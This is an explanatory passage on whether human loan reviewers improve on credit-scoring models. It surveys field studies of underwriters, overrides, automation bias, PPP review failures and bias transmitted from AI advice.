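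These methods require little beyond an analyst's time, but Kozodoi and colleagues found little evidence in earlier studies that the established ones improve credit scoring. They developed a more careful form of self-learning that leaves out the declined applicants least like past borrowers, because the model has too little data on similar people, and those most like past borrowers, because they add little information. A simple model labels the rest, since its probabilities tend to be better calibrated, and a more powerful model is then trained on the result.

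This method did better than the older ones on their data. They could confirm that only because a lender had already funded loans to people it would normally have declined.

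## Do human reviewers make better lending decisions than the model alone?

The good reviewer's error rates in the earlier examples were hypothetical. Field studies of real underwriters rarely measure such rates because lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Most studies instead compare the profit or the default rate on loans that the lender made.

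On that evidence, underwriters who decide loans in place of a model do worse than the model. Underwriters who see a model's recommendation and can change it sometimes do better, mainly when they learn information the model doesn't have. The closest thing to a test of a referral band comes from American mortgages, and the result is discouraging.

### Underwriters in place of a model

The clearest comparison comes from car loans. In 2013, one of the ten largest auto lenders in the US introduced automated underwriting but kept its human underwriters. It randomly assigned each application to the machine or an underwriter, with equal chances. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million of these applications, from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states. Roughly 140,000 became loans.

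The underwriters' loans had an average profitability of 26.4 percent, and the machine's loans were 2.7 percentage points (10.2 percent) more profitable. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, yet their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8 percent) lower.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier or more complex, the underwriters' results worsened sharply, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The machine's profit advantage was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The advantage was also larger for borrowers with high debts relative to income.

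Jansen and colleagues defined a loan as complex if they expected a large error in predicting whether it would default, which is close to what a tiered lender means by low confidence. So the underwriters did worst relative to the machine on the kind of application that a tiered system tends to send to human reviewers.

Part of the gap may come from the underwriters' incentives rather than their ability to judge risk. Lenders bid against each other for a dealership's loans, so an underwriter can win one by offering a lower rate. For risky borrowers, this lender required a special exception and a higher rate if the loan was above 125 percent of the car's value. Underwriters favored risky borrowers just below that line, where they could still bid low. After three years, the machine's loans just below the line had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' loans and a profit 7.5 points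 higher. An underwriter who reviews referrals at a lender that does not bid for loans would not have this reason to be lenient.

The experiment had no third group in which an underwriter reviewed the machine's decision, so it shows that this lender was right to automate, but not that human review would have been useless. It also measured profit per loan, and only about 7 percent of applications became loans, so it does not show whether the underwriters or the machine rejected more good borrowers.

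In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), accounting researcher Miao Liu examined why loan officers fall short, using more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no scoring model at the time. It assigned borrowers to officers at random, and the officers mainly decided how much to lend, because the interest rate was fixed. They could see a file of recorded data and phone the borrower for more information.

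Liu trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment, then tested a rule that gave larger loans to the borrowers most likely to repay. On the remaining loans, the rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38 percent. Nobody lent money under this rule, so the figure depends on how borrowers would have handled loans of a different size.

The model found 147 variables that strongly predicted repayment, while each officer used only 25 to 56. Officers also overreacted to striking figures, such as a very large negative entry in the accounts. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1 percent had such an entry, compared with 15.8 percent of those who did not default. The entry therefore nearly doubles the odds of default, but officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified.

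The officers were better at gathering information. Liu built a model of each officer that predicted the officer's decisions from the recorded data. The part of the decisions that the model could not explain presumably came from soft information, meaning things that do not fit on a form, such as a borrower's account of why sales fell. This part strongly predicted how the loans turned out. A striking figure distorted the officers' judgment of the file, but it also prompted them to ask useful questions and gather more soft information.

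### Underwriters who can change the model's answer

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what human judgment adds to a model's credit recommendations. They studied trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment all used Credit2B, a platform that scores business customers with a neural network and recommends how much credit to give each one.

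The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended amount. The platform told them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation but could still depart from it. The slider group's departures from the model grew by 18 percent more than the other group's.

Suppliers with the slider had customers who later paid better and had better credit scores. These suppliers did not give more credit overall, so the improvement came from moving credit between customers. The improvement appeared only among very opaque firms, meaning private companies with neither public accounts nor social media profiles. For private firms with social media profiles, suppliers did equally well with or without the slider.

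The slider increased credit risk among customers whom several suppliers were competing for. However, future orders from these customers rose by more, so the suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment would classify accepting that risk as a mistake.

Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short and that trade credit differs from other lending. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. The study compares more human discretion with less, so it cannot show how the model would have performed alone.

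The most detailed study of bank-style lending, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the records of a lender in Zhejiang, China, that serves small business owners. The lender relied on loan officers until 2020 and on a model alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back. One reason was a new 24 percent cap on its interest rates, so the model could no longer offset a high risk with a high rate. The lender also wanted to reach more kinds of small business, for which soft information presumably matters more.

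The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial and a loan amount, interest rate and term. The lender then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the model.

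| Average | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The model had recommended denying 61 percent of these loans. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off, and that seems to fit this lender well.

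The officers added an average of 1,044 yuan (about $145) in profit per loan. This leaves out their pay, which is probably small by comparison. At another lender, where each officer earned about $7,500 and screened 700 applications a year, VoxEU's *Why hire loan officers* put the cost at around $11 per application. But in about 43 percent of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

### How solid is the officers' gain?

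Nobody can observe what the lender would have earned by following the model, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate it. In their worked example, the model recommends a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer grants 200,000 yuan at 13.8 percent. The customer borrows 100,000 yuan. The researchers assume that the customer would have borrowed half as much with half the credit line.

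The loan earned 5,933 yuan. The researchers estimate that it would have earned 3,491 yuan on the model's terms, so they credit the officer with the additional 2,442 yuan. But the lender would have earned 7.0 percent of the amount borrowed on the model's terms, compared with only 5.9 percent on the officer's. If it could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar customer on the model's terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan from the two loans, about 1,050 yuan more than it did with the officer. The officers' average gain may therefore come largely from lending more, which a lender could also do by setting its model to offer larger loans. Chen and colleagues found that differences in loan size explained most of the differences in profit.

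In a conference discussion that shares the study's title, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) objects most to another assumption, that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger payments push the borrower into default, the calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it misses much of the harm the officer did. Chen and colleagues found mostly similar patterns when they repeated their analysis on loans that had not defaulted. That check does not answer Liu's objection, because it excludes the loans in which an officer's generosity caused a default.

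The sample also contains only approved loans, possibly because the lender doesn't keep data on applicants it rejects. If officers often declined people whom the model would have approved, the study misses the good customers among them. Chen and colleagues report that officers rarely did this. Liu suggests asking the lender how often it happened, and would worry little if the share were below 5 percent but much more at 20 to 30 percent.

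Finally, few borrowers in the study failed to repay what they had borrowed. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender pursued late payers hard, sometimes contacting their relatives and business partners. In the referral formula, this means the loss on a default was small. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether officers can spot borrowers who would cost the lender most of the loan, and spotting them is the main benefit of a referral in the invented examples.

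### What the reviewer knows that the model does not

Chen and colleagues' comparisons between loans are more useful than the average gain, since many of the errors in the estimate probably affect all loans similarly. The next table shows how much the officer's contribution changed with each feature of a loan, in percentage points of the amount lent. The average contribution was 0.21 points.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in officer's contribution |
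|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Notes are unusually long | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | 25.6% | –0.23 |
| Officer approved it around a public holiday | 5.0% | –0.38 |
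| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | 17.6% | –0.48 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | 12.6% | –0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41.1% | –0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | –1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | –1.47 |

The top five rows concern soft information. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now complete. Officers learn facts like these by asking, and credit files rarely include them.

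The benefits are probably somewhat overstated. Officers write these notes to justify an approval, so the sample includes favorable facts but leaves out most unfavorable ones, which were in the declined applications. Liu points out that officers may approve a borderline applicant only when they think they know something good about the applicant, which would make soft information look more valuable than it is.

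When an officer requested documents that the model had already processed, Chen and colleagues took it as a sign that the officer distrusted the model. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." They also count the last row as distrust, because officers should know that the model is better at weighing complicated debts. This is a weaker measure, since an officer may trust the model and still misjudge a borrower with five other loans. Whatever the cause, the result agrees with the car loan experiment, where underwriters also did badly on complex files.

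A model can sometimes learn to make the same changes a human reviewer would. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied a lender that let managers adjust a scorecard's ratings of commercial loans, and found that fairly simple algorithms could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95 percent accuracy. Those ratings differed substantially from the scorecard's, partly because the scorecard did not distinguish enough between industries. A lender in this position could build the managers' adjustments into its model and avoid most of the reviews. However, the accuracy figure measures only how predictable the managers' ratings were, so it does not show that they were right.

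Reviewers may also reach different conclusions from the same information. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) studied LendingClub, an American lending platform where an algorithm set the interest rate and staff then verified some borrowers. The platform chose some of these borrowers at random, even when their applications did not require verification. Using data from 2007 to 2020, the researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

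The verified borrowers received significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. A higher rate can itself cause a default by making payments harder to afford, so the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from the reviewers' judgment of risk. They concluded that the reviewers had mainly noticed risks that the algorithm missed.

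LendingClub verified some borrowers at random but others for a reason. If that reason does not appear in the data, matching borrowers on credit profiles cannot control for it, and whatever triggered the check may explain some of the reviewers' apparent skill. Woo and colleagues think reviewers raised some rates out of caution, so a good borrower picked at random may have paid more than an identical borrower who was not picked.

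AI may soon take over some of this work. In December 2025, LendingClub was piloting AI to verify documents, and its technology chief said that checking an income or address by hand used to take more than 24 hours (McDonald, 2025, *LendingClub streamlines document verification to seconds with AI*). If a model can read the payslip, the reviewer's remaining advantage is what they learn by talking to the applicant.

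### When the reviewer can see the model's reasons

A reviewer who has an advantage over the model also has to know when to override it. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who overrides it at random will be wrong nine times out of ten. Even a well-informed reviewer makes decisions worse by overriding too often.

Reviewers need to be right more often when they approve applicants the model declined than when they decline applicants it approved. With the earlier cut-off of 13 percent, approving declined applicants is worthwhile only if at least 87 percent of them repay, while declining approved applicants is worthwhile if more than 13 percent of them would have defaulted. A reviewer who approves ten declined applicants, two of whom default, has lost the lender money despite being right about the other eight.

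Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) report a field experiment on how people decide when to override an algorithm in *The Power of Disagreement*. Evaluators judged loan applications using the algorithm's recommendation, with either limited or rich information about the applicant and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the benefit varied across the four combinations.

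Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained the result in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The whole gain came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. These corrections mainly reduced false declines, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

*The Power of Disagreement* found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more usefully when its reasons contradicted each other or did not seem to fit the case. For example, a system might recommend declining an applicant while listing a stable job and a long record of payments as the main factors. Showing evaluators the reasons did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. When people and the algorithm made decisions differently,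 they disagreed more, but the results were no better. A lender therefore gains little by hiring reviewers just because they think differently from its model.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, human evaluators significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. With only one of these, they added nothing to the machine's decisions. Having both seems to have made them reconsider the case. They connected details that were new to them with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections led them to correct the machine's mistakes.

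This suggests that lenders should give reviewers the full file and the model's main reasons. Many referral screens presumably show little more than a score and a reason code.

The next experiment, in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), removed the reviewers' main advantage by giving them no useful information that the model lacked. In it, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors approved or denied simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some participants saw no AI output, some saw the model's probability, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold.

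Participants who saw only whether the score was above or below 50 percent were 6 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full probability. They were also about 7 percent faster than the full-probability group. Less information led to better decisions because a precise number made it easier for people to talk themselves out of following a good recommendation.

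The 4-point gain closed only 40 percent of the gap to the best possible decisions. The participants had no useful information of their own, so their best policy was to always follow the model's recommendation. Even the most accurate group fell about 6 points short of what that policy would have achieved. An underwriter who only rereads the file may also have no useful information of their own. The experiment was artificial and the stakes were tiny, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a real lender.

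Richer explanations helped in the field experiments, whereas a cruder signal helped here, probably because the evaluators in the field could add new information. A reviewer who can call the applicant can use the model's reasons to decide what to ask, but when reviewers can't learn anything new, extra detail gives them more chances to depart from the model for no good reason.

### Pay, pressure and who decides

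Incentives can make the same loan officer worsen lending decisions instead of improving them. The lender in Chen and colleagues' study displayed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. When officers were behind their colleagues, their contribution fell by 0.70 points, more than three times the average contribution. Falling behind affected 41 percent of loans, so it probably cost the lender far more than favoritism toward borrowers from the officer's home province, which did more harm per loan but was rare.

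Until July 2024, the lender did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. From July 1, it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and to the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year:

- Soft information became more valuable, especially notes on family support and business prospects.
- Home ties and remote areas no longer had a significant effect on the officer's contribution.
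- The effect of being behind colleagues got worse.
- Both signs of distrust in the model did more damage than before.
- Peak hours and holidays, which had made no significant difference in the first half, now reduced the officer's contribution.

Holding officers accountable for defaults seems to have made them more careful about favors and more willing to investigate. It may also have made them more confident in their own judgment, or more anxious to show that they had used it. There was no comparison group, and the lender separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so accountability may not explain all of these changes.

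*Making Sense of Soft Information* also found that relying on soft information led to significantly worse loans on busy days, before weekends and around holidays. On a busy day, a one-standard-deviation increase in its use raised the probability of a write-off by about 10 percent of the average rate. A surge in referrals may therefore remove the advantage that justifies sending files to people.

A score can also change how hard people work. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomized trial at a bank that was adopting a credit-scoring tool. Access to the scores significantly increased the effort that credit committees put into applications that were difficult to evaluate, and the number they completed. Output rose almost as much in a version of the trial designed to test whether committees work harder when they expect their managers to be better informed.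 A lender might get some of this effect by having underwriters record a decision before they see the model's, though they wouldn't see the model's reasons until afterward either.

In most of these studies, a person made the final decision. Liu's first study suggests another arrangement, in which the underwriter gathers the soft information and the model weighs it with the other data. This would use underwriters' skill at gathering information without relying on their weaker ability to weigh it. It would require a model trained on underwriters' notes, and underwriters might learn to write whatever gets a loan approved. None of these lending experiments tested this arrangement.

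### Applications that a rule selects for review

Most of the evidence concerns people who handled every application or a random share of them. The exception is a study of the FHA's 2013 rule, which sent borrowers with low credit scores and high debt payments to manual underwriting.

| Study | Role of the person | Applications the person handled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Decides instead of the machine | Random half | Lower profit, especially on complex loans |
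| Liu (2020) | Decides without a model | All | A model could have raised profit by at least 38% |
| Costello and colleagues | Can adjust the model's recommendation | All | Better credit risk for very opaque firms only |
| Chen and colleagues | Decides after the model's recommendation | All | Higher estimated profit on average, lower on 43% of loans |
| Woo and colleagues | Checks the borrower after the algorithm | Random share, plus cases that required a check | Higher rates, and adjustments that predicted default |
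| Gao and colleagues | Decides by manual underwriting | Low score and high debt payments | Less lending, with little effect on default risk |

Gao, Yi and Zhang (2023), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, studied what happened when the FHA dropped the rule in August 2016 and let its algorithm assess these borrowers again. They looked at how loans clustered around the rule's threshold, where debt payments equal 43 percent of income. Such a rule gives borrowers and lenders a reason to keep debt payments just below the threshold, for instance by agreeing on a smaller loan. The size of the cluster therefore helps researchers estimate how much lending the rule prevents.

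Dropping the rule led to a large increase in lending to the affected borrowers, with little change in interest rates or default risk. Default risk should have risen more if underwriters had been good at picking out the bad risks among the people they turned away. The manual process seems to have rejected good and bad borrowers in similar proportions, much like the useless reviewer in the earlier table. Gao and colleagues also conclude that human discretion played a limited role.

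This is consistent with the FHA's stated reason for restoring some manual reviews in 2019, that it had too many high-risk loans. More people with low scores got mortgages after 2016, and they defaulted about as often as their recorded characteristics suggested. The FHA could reasonably dislike that outcome, but it could also have reduced the number of such loans by moving a cut-off, without using underwriters.

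The result may reflect how lenders handled referrals more than how well underwriters judged them. Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders*, covering the 2019 change, reported that many smaller lenders refuse to underwrite by hand because the resulting mortgages are harder to sell. If lenders did the same before 2016, many of the missing borrowers never had a review. Underwriters who did read the files may have judged them well.

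The FHA's rule also selected borrowers for high risk, and a model is not necessarily unsure about a risky applicant. The car loan experiment is still the best evidence on low-confidence cases. It randomly assigned applications to underwriters or the machine, so its results for complex loans amount to a randomized test on uncertain cases. Underwriters did worse than the machine on those loans, but they were deciding in its place, whereas a reviewer who is referred a file usually receives the model's assessment with it. *Out of Balance?* describes a microlender closer to the tiered design, whose guidelines use a risk score to recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting. However, the paper examines whether loan evaluators follow the guidelines, not whether the extra contact leads to better loans.

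Liu, discussing the Chinese study, proposes a test that would come closer. It would compare applications that score just above the model's approval threshold with those just below it. Their scores are almost the same, but the model recommends approving the first group and declining the second. The comparison would show whether soft information drives the officers' changes in these borderline cases. The lender already has the necessary scores.

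Results from ordinary years may also understate how much human reviewers contribute in a crisis. In a paper on automated and human underwriting, Khoei notes that earlier research has focused on stable periods, and suggests that lenders avoid full automation because automated systems do relatively worse when the economy is uncertain.

A lender with a referral band could run the missing experiment itself by letting the model decide a random half of the band's applications and sending the other half to underwriters. It should compare profit per application, not per loan, because a declined application then counts as zero and the lender doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid. Around 600 applications in each half would usually be enough to detect the good reviewer's average gain of about $215 per application. The invented lender would receive that many in less than five weeks,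 but would then have to wait for the loans to be repaid or go bad. If the true gain were a quarter as large, the lender would need 16 times as many applications.

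## When does human review fail, and who bears the cost?

Most reviewers in the field experiments could read the file and were free to disagree with the model. Review is worth much less when reviewers accept whatever the model recommends, lack the time or authority to disagree, or favor some applicants for reasons unrelated to repayment. These failures cost the lender money in fees and bad loans. Applicants face delays and wrong refusals, and in one American loan program taxpayers covered most of the losses.

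### Reviewers who accept the model's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it. In the referral formulas, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation to approve has an *a* of 1 and a *b* of 0. These add up to 1, so the review isn't worth any fee. The invented lender would pay $8,000 for its 200 referrals and get the same decisions the model would have made alone.

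How often a reviewer agrees with the model does not show whether human review is failing. Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 referred files, and two reviewers each agree with it 95 times. One corrects five of the model's mistakes and gets 95 files right, while the other overrules five correct answers and gets 85 right.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, points out that proving a reviewer relied too much on an automated system requires knowing what the reviewer should have decided. That is especially hard when the decision has to be fair as well as accurate, because people disagree about what is fair. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only viable proof for now.

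A lender can get more direct evidence by planting test files that contain a known mistake, such as a salary counted twice. A reviewer who notices half of such mistakes has a 3 percent chance of missing five in a row, so five files are enough to identify someone who never checks. Telling a reviewer who notices 80 percent of mistakes from one who notices 60 percent would take about 80 files each. Airports test screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. There seems to be no published trial of this in lending. Planted files also can only test whether reviewers notice errors in the file, not whether they can predict who will default.

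Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own assessment before they see the model's prediction. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested this. Green and Chen built a model from 206,913 loans that LendingClub had made in 2015, then asked 732 people recruited online to estimate the risk of default. Each person judged 40 borrowers and earned more for accurate estimates.

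Some participants had no help from the model. The others got its estimate in one of five ways:

- on its own
- already filled in as the answer, which they could change
- after they had recorded their own estimate, which they could then revise
- with the main reasons for it
- on its own, followed by the loan's actual outcome once they had answered

Participants who recorded their own estimate first did best. Every other version also reliably improved accuracy except the one that revealed each loan's outcome. Although feedback is an obvious way to train reviewers, a single default is weak evidence of whether an estimate was good, and a participant who reacts to it may do worse on the next loan.

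Participants did not learn when to trust the model in any version. They could not tell how accurate they or the model were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. They were not loan officers and could not ask borrowers for information, so real underwriters may benefit more or less than they did from recording a view first.

Tian Lu told ASU News that "sensitivity to inconsistency" was what mattered in the microloan experiments. A lender could therefore train reviewers to look for places where the model's reasons don't fit the loan file, rather than telling them to be more suspicious, which probably won't help.

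### Reviewers who read a machine-written summary

Over-reliance is harder to avoid when a language model has also summarized the applicant's documents. If the summary leaves out a debt, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice the omission, however careful they are. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the automated recommendation doesn't help either, because that view is based on the same summary.

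Suppose a language model makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 files. Reviewers who read the original documents cost $40 per file and catch 40 of the mistakes. Reviewers who read summaries instead cost $10 per file and catch 10. Reviewing from summaries saves the lender $30,000 but lets 30 more mistakes through. If each default costs $6,000, the saving disappears once five of those 30 mistakes lead to defaults.

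Having a model check its own summary would add little, because language models tended to repeat their mistakes in the MortarBench tests. Some also labeled deposits as possibly foreign because of the sender's name. A reviewer who sees that label in a summary may ask the applicant for more paperwork without realizing that the label was based only on a name.

A lender could have reviewers check income and debts in the original documents before they open the summary. It could also withhold the summary from a random share of files and compare how many mistakes reviewers find with and without it. This comparison would provide real catch rates to replace the invented ones above.

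### Reviewers without the time or authority to disagree

During the Covid pandemic, the US government guaranteed forgivable loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program. Private lenders made the loans, and many relied on financial technology companies to check the applications. According to *We Are Not the Fraud Police* (2022), a staff report from the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, at least tens of billions of dollars probably went to ineligible or fraudulent applicants.

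One of these companies, Blueacorn, handled more than 1.7 million applications and sent 739,282 approved ones to lenders in 2021. Its software screened applications, then people reviewed the documents. The report gives several figures for how long a review was supposed to take.

| Source of the figure | Time per file |
|---|---|
| Former contractor, describing what reviewers were told | Less than 30 seconds |
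| Former reviewer's complaint to the government | 90 to 120 seconds (30 to 40 files an hour) |
| Supervisor's minimum pace | 2 minutes |
| Outside firm's offer, which Blueacorn accepted at $3 per file | 90 seconds |

Some of the testimony is anonymous, but Blueacorn's written instructions support it. In them, the company told reviewers to accept a document if they doubted it but were not certain, and not to compare driver's licenses with genuine examples. It said reviewers had been marking too many documents as fraudulent. One former reviewer reported submitting at least 300 loans on the first day, without any training.

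Blueacorn argued that ordinary reviewers could spot only the crudest fakes and that its specialist teams were better at finding fraud. But the specialists saw only applications that a reviewer or someone else had already flagged, so pressure to flag fewer files weakened both checks. A tiered lender has the same problem if its senior underwriters see only the files that junior underwriters refer to them.

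The company's incentives help explain why reviewers lacked time and authority. Blueacorn received more than $1 billion in fees and spent $8.7 million on fraud prevention. It earned money when a loan went through, while the government took the loss if the borrower was a fraud. In the referral formulas, *L* was close to zero for the people running the review, so they had little financial reason to pay for even a perfect reviewer.

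The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found similar problems at Kabbage, an online lender. Kabbage cut its risk and account review staff from 84 in April 2020 to 42 by June and gave work to temporary contractors. It funded about $3.1 billion of these loans in May and June. In early June, one manager told fraud reviewers to decline any account they were not completely sure about. Six weeks later, another told them they needed a convincing reason to decline applicants who had sent all the requested documents. Reviewers asked for the rules in writing. A risk manager also told staff to remember that the risk was the government's, not Kabbage's.

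A third company, Bluevine, had a lot of fraud at first. Celtic Bank, one of its partner banks, kept checking Bluevine's controls and pressed it to add software and manual reviews, and fraud then fell steeply. About 10 percent of Celtic's loans in the program had at least one suspicious feature, compared with nearly 20 percent at Cross River, a partner bank that supervised less closely. The banks may have had different applicants, and Bluevine changed its software and its reviews together, so it isn't clear how much the human reviewers contributed. Still, this is better evidence than exists for most remedies, and it suggests that someone outside the review team has to care about the losses.

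Two of Blueacorn's founders later went to prison, but not for rushing reviews, and neither case settled whether a 30-second review was acceptable. A court sentenced Stephanie Hockridge to ten years in November 2025 for her part in a scheme that used fabricated documents to get more than $63 million in loans, according to *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced to 10 Years* (2025), a news release from the Small Business Administration's inspector general. Her husband, Nathan Reis, pleaded guilty to a fraud charge and also got ten years, as ABC15's *Blueacorn co-founder Nathan Reis sentenced to 10 years in prison* reported.

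### Reviewers with biases of their own

A reviewer with plenty of time and authority may use them to discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from banking and half from human resources.

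The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In the lending task, each received 100 tokens (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how many to pay back. In the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" AI, which did not.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to no AI, 474 to the fair AI and 477 to the generic AI. They told the professionals which kind they had and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

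The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The next table shows the effect on the bankers' results, using figures from the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

| Average repayment per 100 tokens lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
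|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers did no better with AI than without it, and would have earned more by following it. The bottom row may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

Although the AI influenced decisions only weakly, it still passed on its bias. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favored women and Germans. The generic AI favored men and, less strongly, Germans, and it shifted the professionals' choices toward both. The two publications differ on the result for gender. The conference paper reports that the generic AI produced discrimination against women, while the detailed results in the full report show that it reduced the overall bias against men and created a bias against women among male professionals.

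Reviewers did not correct the biased AI. The fair AI reduced the gender bias, but German professionals who used it still favored German applicants. People's own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

This finding applies less clearly to lenders. Bankers who had no AI showed no significant bias by gender, nationality or age, so the initial bias came mainly from the human resources professionals. Choosing between two strangers in a game also differs from deciding whether one applicant should get a loan.

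A hiring experiment at the University of Washington found that people followed biased advice more closely. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signaled their race. Participants chose first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored the bias. People relied on AI to different degrees in the two experiments, but in both, biased advice made their decisions more biased in the same direction.

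Asking reviewers about their own behavior is a poor check on it. In the European experiment, professionals rated the generic and fair AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had explained the difference. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it. The 13 professionals interviewed tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides and monitoring the final decisions, not just the model, for bias, but they did not test either remedy.

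### Would a second reviewer help?

Two people who review a file separately can catch each other's mistakes, but the result depends on how the lender resolves their disagreements. Suppose one prejudiced reviewer declines 30 percent of the good applicants from some group, while the other reviewers decline 10 percent.

| Rule | Good applicants in the group declined |
|---|---|
| One of the two reviewers, chosen at random | 20% |
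| Both reviewers must approve | 37% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 6.4% |

When one reviewer is prejudiced against a group, requiring two approvals gives that reviewer a veto and makes the harm worse. Adding a third reviewer removes most of the harm, but about a third of the group's good applicants would need that extra review.

Requiring two approvals can still help protect against bad loans. If two good reviewers make independent mistakes, requiring both to approve cuts the share of defaulters approved from 30 to 9 percent but raises the share of good applicants declined from 10 to 19 percent. At $40 per review, the second review is worthwhile for the lender only when the default probability is above about 9 percent. It raises the lender's gain from $430 to $483 at the 13 percent cut-off, but reduces it from $85 to $31 at 5 percent.

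These figures are optimistic because real reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Neither reviewer can foresee a borrower losing their job, and two colleagues may share the same prejudice. If both also read the same machine-written summary or see each other's notes, the lender may be paying for a second review that adds nothing.

### Why thin-file applicants bear more of the cost

Even a fair and careful reviewer can leave some groups worse off, because the model tends to refer applicants with thin credit files for human review more often. These applicants wait longer, have to find extra documents and depend more on one person's judgment.

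Suppose a lender refers 50 percent of good applicants with thin files and 25 percent of those with established files to a human reviewer. In both groups, 10 percent of those referred give up when asked for more documents, and the reviewer declines 10 percent of the rest. The lender then loses 9.5 percent of all good thin-file applicants through referral, compared with 4.8 percent of the others, although the reviewer treated both groups identically. The model would have refused some of these people anyway, and the reviewer approves others it would have refused, so referral isn't always a disadvantage. But everyone referred faces the delay and paperwork.

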